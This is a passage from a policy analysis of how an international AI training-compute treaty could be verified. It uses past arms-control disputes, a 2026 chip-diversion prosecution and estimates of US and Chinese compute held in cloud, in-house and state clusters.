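The samples showed that the declaration was false, but the IAEA couldn't tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright thought it might be 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

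### Iraq's growth medium and Syria's amendments

After the Gulf War, in April 1991, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and nuclear material. Iraq denied for four years that it had a biological weapons program, but foreign suppliers' records contradicted the denial. By early 1995, UN inspectors had established that Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, in 1988 alone. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year.

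In July 1995, Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

The growth medium case is a close precedent for checking a provider's chip inventory against a foreign chipmaker's sales records, which the host state can't rewrite.

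Iraq's earlier lies also made others doubt it when it told the truth. It had secretly destroyed much of its weapons stock in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. The United States and Britain treated the weapons it could not account for as evidence that Iraq was still hiding them, and invaded in 2003. American investigators later found no stockpiles. A cloud provider that deletes its logs could likewise leave an honest government unable to prove that it complied.

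Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors from the OPCW, which implements the convention, then found traces of nerve agents and their ingredients at places where Syria had declared none. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times.

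In 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that it was most likely made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in the country's chemical weapons program.

Most of the chemical weapons stockpile Syria declared was real, and destroying it was worthwhile. But inspectors could confirm every declared tonne without learning whether the declaration was complete. Sampling a cloud provider's customer list has the same problem, because it can't show whether the provider left customers off the list.

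### The dummy servers

A recent American case involves AI chips themselves, though the defendants are individuals, not a government. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the group sent servers on to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to count, first the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025 and then US Commerce Department inspectors that December.

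*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes claims that the defendants also worked to lift the compliance team's holds on shipments, arranged a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space.

One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant hasn't appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

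The Justice Department didn't explain in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious. The evidence it described includes surveillance footage of two men preparing the replicas and messages about where in China to send the real servers, neither of which came from the provider's paperwork or from counting boxes.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that machines work, examine labels for tampering, and verify the identity of everyone they meet. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Despite this case, Avellar and Grunewald give on-site inspections their highest effectiveness rating. They give document checks their lowest because documents are easy to forge.

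Checking electricity use might have exposed the scheme sooner. If the servers cost about $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would have bought about 62,500 chips. At 1.25 kilowatts each, these would draw about 78 megawatts when working, while replicas would draw none. Real servers still in their boxes wouldn't draw power either, but a company would need a very good reason to leave so many unused. That many H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 days at 40% utilization.

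### What a clean set of records is worth

These cases suggest that a cheating state's records will often look fine. The more often a cheating state would pass a check, the less a clean set of records should reassure the verifier.

Suppose the verifier starts with a 10% suspicion that a state is cheating. A compliant state's records pass inspection 95% of the time, since honest companies make mistakes, and a cheating state's records pass 80% of the time. If the records pass, the chance that the state is cheating is

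(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 8.6%.

Reading thousands of pages has lowered the verifier's suspicion that the state is cheating by only 1.4 percentage points. Suppose the verifier instead uses an independent check, such as a power meter that it helped install. A compliant state still passes 95% of the time, but a cheating state passes only 20% of the time, so a pass lowers the suspicion to about 2.3%.

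The same figures are easier to follow as 1,000 imaginary cases, in 100 of which the state is cheating:

| Result | Cheating states | Compliant states | Chance that a state with this result is cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Records pass | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Records fail | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Independent check passes | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Independent check fails | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Nobody knows the real rates, but the example doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If a cheating state could forge records well enough to pass the same 95% of the time as an honest state, a pass would leave the suspicion at 10%. A careful forger might even pass more often than an honest state, because it can remove the small errors that real records contain. If it passed 99% of the time, a pass would raise the suspicion slightly, to 10.4%.

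Collecting more records doesn't necessarily help. Four clean quarterly reports would lower the suspicion to about 5.3% if each were an independent test, but they would lower it by much less if one method of forgery worked for all four.

### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Employees of the provider or the developer can reveal violations that the records omit or misstate. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and nearly ready to use, since they need no new technology. They favor programs that accept reports privately and only about treaty violations, so that employees don't have to publish company secrets. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

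Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. Falsifying a customer record might involve only a few people in billing and operations, but the training run would probably involve many more. However, the researchers may not know that the run is undeclared. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, and people who fear the same police force don't.

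The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret, a germ-weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people even though the country was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. Western governments knew little about the program's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. A hidden training run might last only 90 days, so it could end before any defector revealed it.

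An employee also needs a safe way to report. A hotline run by the host government would be useless if that government had ordered the deception. The treaty could offer asylum and money to the employee and close relatives, but the host government would see this as an invitation to spy. The offer might also attract false reports from people who want to emigrate.

Staff interviews don't depend on somebody coming forward. Inspectors could ask several technicians separately which customer used a particular hall in February, who was on call, and what broke. Even if a forged log answered each question, the technicians would all have to remember the false answers for their accounts to match it. Interviewers could also compare the accounts with repair tickets and shift rotas.

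The host government can coach its staff or insist on sitting in on interviews. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many scientists refused to talk unless an official or a tape recorder was present. Baker and colleagues say better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. An honest employee may also misremember, so one inconsistent answer justifies little more than asking again.

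Insiders can clear a state as well as incriminate it. Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, and this turned out to be largely true.

### From a query to a referral

When the evidence conflicts with the records, the verifier needs a procedure that lets an honest state explain the conflict but limits how long a dishonest one can delay. The North Korean dispute went through five stages. Their dates come from the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), and the table's last column applies the stages to the 20,000 chips.

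| Stage | North Korea | The missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Query | From July 1992, samples conflicted with the declaration, and inspectors asked for an explanation | The verifier asks why the meter readings and the records disagree |
| Clarification | Until early February 1993, the two sides met repeatedly and inspectors took more samples | The host state produces contracts, logs and repair records |
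| Inspection on demand | On February 9, the IAEA formally requested access to two suspected waste sites | Inspectors ask to visit the data center and interview staff |
| Finding | On April 1, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance | The treaty body decides whether the state broke the limit or obstructed the inspection |
| Referral | The board reported the case to the Security Council | Governments decide what to do about it |

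About nine months passed between the first inconsistencies and the finding, long enough to carry out the 90-day training run three times. An AI treaty would need deadlines of days for the early stages and a way to preserve evidence in the meantime. It could require the provider to freeze its logs and stop moving equipment as soon as the verifier sends a query.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's written procedure is faster. Once a state requests a challenge inspection, the OPCW notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country, and the state must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China. If the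 draft adopted the convention's rule, an inspection would go ahead unless both countries objected.

### When the state says no

The IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its agreement by denying access, without having to prove that it had hidden plutonium. The board separately found that inspectors could not verify that all the plutonium remained in peaceful use. North Korea argued that the two sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on another country's intelligence. The IAEA replied that calling a site military didn't exempt it from inspection when there was good reason to think it relevant, and offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets.

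Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, too, a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although managed access lets it protect unrelated secrets. States that don't cooperate can lose rights in the treaty's organization, the OPCW, and serious cases can go to the UN. OPCW members suspended Syria's vote in 2021.

Making refusal a violation also makes it stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose that, without such a rule, 60% of cheating states and 10% of honest ones would refuse an inspection. If a verifier initially put the chance that a state was cheating at 10%, a refusal would raise that estimate to 40%. If the rule reduced the refusal rate among honest states to 2%, while cheating states refused as often as before, a refusal would raise the estimate to about 77%. This would work only if honest states trusted the verifier with their secrets, and some cheating states might admit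 inspectors and hope they find nothing.

Enforcement was the weakest part of the North Korean case. On March 12, 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Security Council merely invited it to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but still didn't admit inspectors to the two sites. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer learn much from the fuel about past plutonium production.

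A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's nuclear program but postponed the two inspections by at least five years. Fischer thought the delay was probably worth accepting if the deal really ended the weapons program. He was less happy about the Security Council's reluctance to act. China, like the United States, can veto the Council's decisions, so the Council would have the same problem if either country broke an AI treaty. Three months' notice of withdrawal would also be enough time for the 90-day run, so an AI treaty would need a longer notice period, with inspections continuing until it ended.

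### Containing false alarms

Most discrepancies will be innocent. Blix told the Security Council that errors in nuclear declarations were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up. In the example above, 45 of the 125 states that failed the independent check were complying. A verifier that treated one failure as a finding of noncompliance would wrongly accuse all 45, even though the test is a good one.

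A second test would help a great deal. Suppose the verifier uses both the records check and the independent check, and their errors are unrelated. About 88% of states that failed both would be cheating, but only 16% of cheating states would fail both. The verifier could therefore open a query after either failure and reserve formal accusations for cases with stronger evidence. Queries would then go to 84% of cheating states and just under 10% of honest ones.

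The early stages should also be quiet. The IAEA first asked North Korea for an informal visit because it would be less dramatic than a special inspection. The IAEA's board later examined the confidential evidence in a closed session. Inspectors dropped one suspected site after a visit convinced them it was unrelated to the nuclear program. An AI verifier could let providers correct small mistakes without penalty and record who made each correction and whether it came before or after the query.

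States might also make accusations to spy on a competitor or disrupt its work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay some of the inspection's costs. That expense would hardly deter the United States or China, but a public finding of abuse might make other countries less willing to support the next request.

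### How much doubt to accept

Somebody still has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not scientific results. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

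A hypothetical example shows why experts couldn't settle the matter. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten were secret tests, three inspections would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have about an 81% chance. The difference between three and seven inspections therefore depended on how many secret tests a cheater would need and how soon the other side needed to find out.

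Opponents of the nuclear test ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but they emphasized the assumptions that made it look easiest. Daley expects the same argument over AI training, where someone can always imagine a training run too small, slow or scattered for the verifier to detect. Daley warns that demands for more certainty require more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. States then restrict access, leaving more uncertainty than before.

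*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by two nuclear experts (Panda and McKeon, 2026), likewise argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. It acknowledges that governments find this hard when the consequences could be enormous. Fear of a Soviet first strike never entirely left American planning, and fear that a rival will cross some AI threshold first could have a similar effect. The essay also points out that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has limited it too.

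The opposing view is that verifiers must assume a determined state will cheat. North Korea, Iraq and Syria all lied to inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated a treaty for years with little risk of an inspection. Cheating might bring larger rewards with AI. Daley accepts that a big enough lead could be lasting and decisive, and the leading state would then have little reason to accept monitoring. A verifier that wrongly trusted its rival might have no chance to correct the mistake.

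This argument supports designing tests that a capable cheater would fail, but it doesn't justify deciding in advance what the results mean. A government that starts with a 50% suspicion can still learn from the independent check above, since a pass would lower its suspicion to about 17%. A government that starts at 100% will stay there whatever the check shows, so it would have no reason to pay for verification, and its rival would have no reason to submit to it. Iraq's experience also suggests that treating every gap as proof of guilt can have terrible results.

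Governments could instead agree, before any dispute begins, on how large a violation must be to matter. They might require, for example, a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days. Daley would have experts test the monitoring system against an agreed list of cheating methods and publish the range of uncertainty, leaving out details that would help evaders. A critic could still object that 90% was too low, but would have to say how much more money should be spent, and how much more secret information disclosed, to raise it.

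The time limit may matter more than the percentage. Daley points out that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He therefore wants checks during training, rapid challenges, and escalating penalties, such as extra inspections and then loss of market access. Quarterly customer records would arrive too late for this unless something else had already prompted the verifier to request them.

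## Whose training appears in cloud records

A customer record exists only if a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, and a verifier can use the record only if a government hands it over. American developers rent chips on a huge scale, mostly from American companies. Chinese developers train partly in China, where foreigners can't obtain the records, and partly in countries such as Malaysia, where the United States already has ways to find out about their training.

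### Who owns the chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined peak speed of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*). Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American companies, and their share has been falling (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026)).

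*The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, puts China's share higher, at 15%, with the United States at 75% and the EU below 5%. It also cites Epoch AI, but its chart probably draws on an older survey of large computing clusters, which covered only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's 5% figure leaves out chips smuggled into China. It also counts rented chips as the cloud company's, whoever the customer is, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a cluster that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia doesn't count as Chinese.

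For a training limit, who uses the chips matters more than who owns them. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers, all American, were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | Whose chips |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Mostly its parent company's |
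| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Mostly its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.93 million of the 6.13 million, so the developers as a group rented about 48% of their computing power from outside companies. The estimates are rough and include experiments and serving users as well as training. Still, half is a reasonable first guess for the share of US frontier training that would leave a customer record.

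The share of training that appears in cloud records can change with a single contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, which until then had mostly used its chips itself. Anthropic has also been planning to buy a large number of chips, which would take some of its training out of its cloud providers' records.

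Epoch AI has no such table for Chinese developers. Its data on owners groups all Chinese companies together, whereas OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centers it rents. This gap is serious because, as Poleg shows in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

### Training inside China

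Outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing power a Chinese site has without seeing any records. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

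Even with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Horinger could break a training limit. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for its capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would put the time between 21 and 80 days.

The images don't show who was using the chips. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a variety of customers. If so, Huawei should have a file on each. Only the Chinese government could demand those files. Huawei also makes the chips and owns the data center, so a verifier couldn't compare its records with a foreign supplier's.

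Similar sites may become more common as China makes more of its own chips. Chinese chipmakers shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, or 41%, according to a market report described in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei shipped about half of the 1.65 million. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this and other claims about Chinese hardware in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

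Even a record held in China might contain less than a verifier expects. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a campus planned for 800 megawatts, with every phase custom-built for one of two internet companies. If the tenants install their own servers, the landlord will have a lease and electricity bills but no log of chip-hours.

### Chinese developers abroad

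Many Chinese developers prefer to train on Nvidia's chips, and some have gone abroad to use them. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. They typically leased data centers owned and run by non-Chinese companies. Offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China.

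The landlords presumably had records of the customer's name, lease, payments and power use. At least one, a data center operator in Singapore, also knew what the computing was for. The operator told the newspaper that customers needed the best chips for cutting-edge models and that the arrangement was "all legally compliant".

The largest reported deal involves ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. They planned to deploy 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, worth about $2.5 billion, in Malaysia, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Cottier and Bye rate a B200 at about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster would equal about 90,000 H100s, more than Horinger. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 days.

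Aolani's records would show which chips ByteDance had, how many and from what date. A verifier could check them against the files of Aivres, the company assembling the servers. The records would also be more accurate than news coverage of the deal. When the deal became public in March 2026, Aolani said it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, only 4% of the planned value.

In a smaller case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers, according to Asia Times, citing another Wall Street Journal report. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the engineers could have performed 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The provider would have known how many servers they rented and for how long, but a network meter wouldn't have recorded a large transfer into the building because the data came in on the drives.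 They could have taken the finished model home the same way.

Nobody outside the industry knows how common such arrangements are. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of the data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure rises to 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Customer records could narrow that range considerably, since the landlords presumably know who their tenants are.

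Even complete records from every host country would miss most Chinese computing. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rentals abroad make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of these rentals are in Southeast Asia, or some 15% of China's total.

Some developers also have reasons to train at home. According to the Financial Times report, DeepSeek was an exception to the move abroad because it had bought many Nvidia chips before the American bans. It was also working with Huawei, which had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters. Chinese companies can't take private data out of the country, so if they customize a model with a Chinese client's data, they have to do it in China.

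### Countries that host both sides

Malaysia's data centers need American chips and Chinese tenants. More than 45% of the country's data center capacity has links to China, by Garcia Herrero's estimate, and the same is true of Thailand's. Lenders have put $48 billion of syndicated loans into Southeast Asian data centers since 2023, with local banks providing the largest known share. Malaysia might lose some tenants if it passed their records to the United States, and might lose access to chips if it refused.

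Malaysia has regulated the chips themselves since July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to send advanced American chips on to other countries, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Later that year, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Nvidia chips smuggled into China from Southeast Asian data centers. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. Once a server leaves for China, the Malaysian data center can no longer record how it is used.

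Some data center operators would also be unreliable sources for inspectors. Bridge and DayOne hold 35% of the capacity of Southeast Asia's ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero traces their ties to China mainly to ByteDance. A company that depends on one customer has a strong incentive to agree with whatever that customer tells an inspector.

The United Arab Emirates has moved closer to the United States. In 2024 the US government made G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. In return, G42 kept its access to Nvidia chips and secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The assurance framework that G42 announced in February 2026 is meant to show how customers use its data centers, so it could also be useful to a treaty verifier.

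China would probably accept evidence from G42 only if a Chinese verifier could also see the files on American customers. G42 might not feel free to agree, because the United States could withhold G42's next shipment of chips. A host that serves both sides is well placed to keep comparable records on both, but it isn't neutral if one side controls its supplies.

### How export controls change the coverage

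The November 2026 export rule may improve the records at first, because the US government learns from license applications who the large Chinese customers are. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, which would make each group's use easier to measure.

Over time the rule could have the opposite effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around the chip restrictions by renting in third countries. If the bureau refuses a license, or the customer leaves before it decides, the foreign provider will have nothing further to record. The Institute for Progress had thought that rentals abroad could reach 32% of China's computing power by 2027. That now looks less likely, though much depends on how many licenses the United States grants.

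Developers who leave Malaysia can't simply move the same work to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, and Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Some of the developers who leave Malaysia would therefore have to train less or use smuggled chips.

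The United States might accept this trade. China would have less computing power, but a larger share of it would be in places where foreigners can't obtain records. The remaining computing power is still large enough to matter for a training limit. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough at 40% utilization for about 126 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year if the chips were used for nothing else.

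### What each side would gain from an exchange

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't tell how China is using computing power, or how it gets around existing rules, without a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme or something similar. Avellar and Grunewald think export controls also give the United States a chance to test methods that could later support an international agreement.

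China's government sees the same controls as an attack on its companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry complained of interference in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It asked for consultation but threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese officials would therefore probably resist a treaty that treated the export rule as a trial run.

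The two governments would also value an exchange of records differently. The United States can already see some Chinese training abroad, so it would have little reason to make concessions for those records and would ask for the ones inside China. By sharing those, China would give up much of the secrecy it has left.

American negotiators could call the exchange one-sided too, because the United States might disclose the records of two of its leading developers and get much less in return. China would gain access to the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power. Alibaba has its own cloud business, so it could train on its own computers without being a cloud customer.

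Host countries would worry that they could lose business to any neighbor that stayed out of the scheme, and that one power might penalize them for helping the other. One set of rules that both powers accepted would suit host countries better than the present arrangement, in which a data center in Johor has to satisfy American officials about its Chinese tenants.

### Quotas, a neutral body and domestic records

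Giving both sides the same number of inspections can make a treaty look fair. The New START nuclear treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. But their arsenals were roughly the same size, unlike the two AI industries.

If each side could pick 377 chip-hours at random from a year and examine what the chip was doing in each, and an examination always exposed a false record, American inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in China. The run would use about 0.79% of the yearly chip-hours of China's million H100-equivalents. The five big American companies own about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, so the same run would use only 0.056% of their chip-hours, and Chinese inspectors would have a 19% chance of finding it.

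China would need about 5,400 picks to reach 95%. A quota proportional to each fleet would give both sides similar odds, but the United States would have to accept 14 inspections for every one in China. The US Senate might find that hard to approve.

A neutral body could address a different complaint, that the United States reads everyone's files. Malaysia could send its records to international inspectors, who would tell the United States and China only whether they had found a violation. China has expressed some support for such institutions. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a 2023 Chinese initiative that backed United Nations discussions about an institution to govern AI, and Xi's July 2026 call for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems".

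The institute wants a treaty and chose encouraging statements, but none commits China to opening a provider's files. The American government's objection to global rules is probably the larger obstacle for now. A neutral body would see only the training covered by its members' records. It could make the Malaysian files fairer to use, but it couldn't obtain Huawei's files unless China agreed.

The gap would narrow more if both countries required their cloud companies to identify every large customer, including their own citizens and firms, and report each one's chip-hours in the same format. Amazon and Microsoft would report on Anthropic and OpenAI, while Huawei and Alibaba would report on the Chinese developers that rent from them. Inspectors would still need independent measurements to check the reports.

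If the reporting duty covered only outside customers, Google could leave out DeepMind's training and Alibaba could leave out its own. The United States and China could then comply in full while some of their largest training runs went unreported.

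## Training on state-owned and in-house clusters

When a company trains AI models on its own chips, there is no customer contract and no separate customer to dispute an invoice. The leading American developers do roughly half their computing this way, and a government with its own supercomputers can do the same. The evidence a verifier can request instead depends on who owns the chips and whether anyone has declared them. A company with a known data center keeps internal logs. A military laboratory probably keeps similar logs but treats them as secret. If a facility is undeclared, the verifier first has to find it.

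### Companies that own their data centers

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center by computing power, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Google's Pryor (North) campus in Oklahoma has 637,000, which at 40% utilization could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four and a half days. Google may rent some of these chips to customers, but its own researchers can use the rest without appearing in customer records.

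A provider can also be too close to a customer for its records to count as independent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also serves it from the Amazon-owned New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which has 818,000 H100-equivalents. Heim and colleagues argue that partners like these have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain when the developer makes rapid progress. The same incentive to report falsely exists when one firm is both provider and developer.

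Heim and colleagues suggest that such firms should face more outside scrutiny and report more, with a whistleblower scheme to help expose false reports. In the longer term, governments could require providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers, and revoke the operating license or cut off the chip supply of any that are not. They could also use antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

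These remedies assume that the government wants honest reports, but under a treaty, the government that issues the license may want to hide the training run. Formal separation also has limits. If Google had to put its data centers into a subsidiary that billed its AI laboratory, DeepMind, the parent company would still own both sides and lose nothing if an invoice was wrong. The two sides would have opposed interests only if Google sold the data centers, which it is unlikely to do just to make its invoices more reliable.

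### Treating internal logs as customer records

Large clusters generally need software to assign chips to jobs, which can log who started each job, how many chips it used, and when it began and ended. A treaty could require a cluster's owner to keep a file on each internal team as if it were a customer, and to report chip-hours in the same format that cloud companies use.

This file could be better evidence than a cloud bill in one respect, because the owner of an in-house cluster knows which model each job trained, while a cloud company mostly can't see what its customers are computing. Baker and colleagues propose that owners and users of large clusters declare their models, data and training code, using technology that keeps the details confidential. They think declaring which clusters a company owns is less sensitive than declaring what it does with them, and they note that the United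 States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The internal file's weakness is that nobody outside the company loses anything if it is false. A treaty could make the file harder to falsify by requiring an entry for every chip, including idle ones, so that the total has to match an inspector's count. Daily fingerprints would prevent later changes to the file. Tax records might also help if the cluster and the research team belong to subsidiaries in different countries. Tax law generally requires one subsidiary to charge the other a market price, so two governments may have a record of the transaction. That could help with DeepMind, which is based in London, but not with a company that does everything in one country.

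Inspectors could also work at the site full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests similar full-time auditors for some AI organizations. While a job was still running, an on-site auditor could ask what a hall of chips was being used for.

Alternatively, the hardware could keep the log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips. The processor would issue "receipts" showing what data the chips had processed and how. Together, these would describe how a trained model was produced. One unsolved problem is that a developer could disguise undeclared computing as data, for example by labeling the output of a hidden run as training examples.

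Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that better on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started at the beginning of 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on logs, external meters and people.

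### Government and military clusters

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses its El Capitan supercomputer mainly for nuclear weapons research. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in the 16-bit format, so at 40% utilization it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 66 days. In October 2025, Nvidia and the US Energy Department announced two systems for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox, due in 2026, would have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equal to about 25,000 H100s, and the later Solstice would have 100,000. Governments publish much less about clusters owned by armed forces or intelligence agencies.

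Some state-owned clusters have outside users. The European Union plans 19 "AI Factories" for small companies, researchers and startups, each with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, according to *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025). The operators would need some record of who received computing time, and a startup would have little reason to help a government falsify it. By contrast, El Capitan's main users work for the weapons laboratories.

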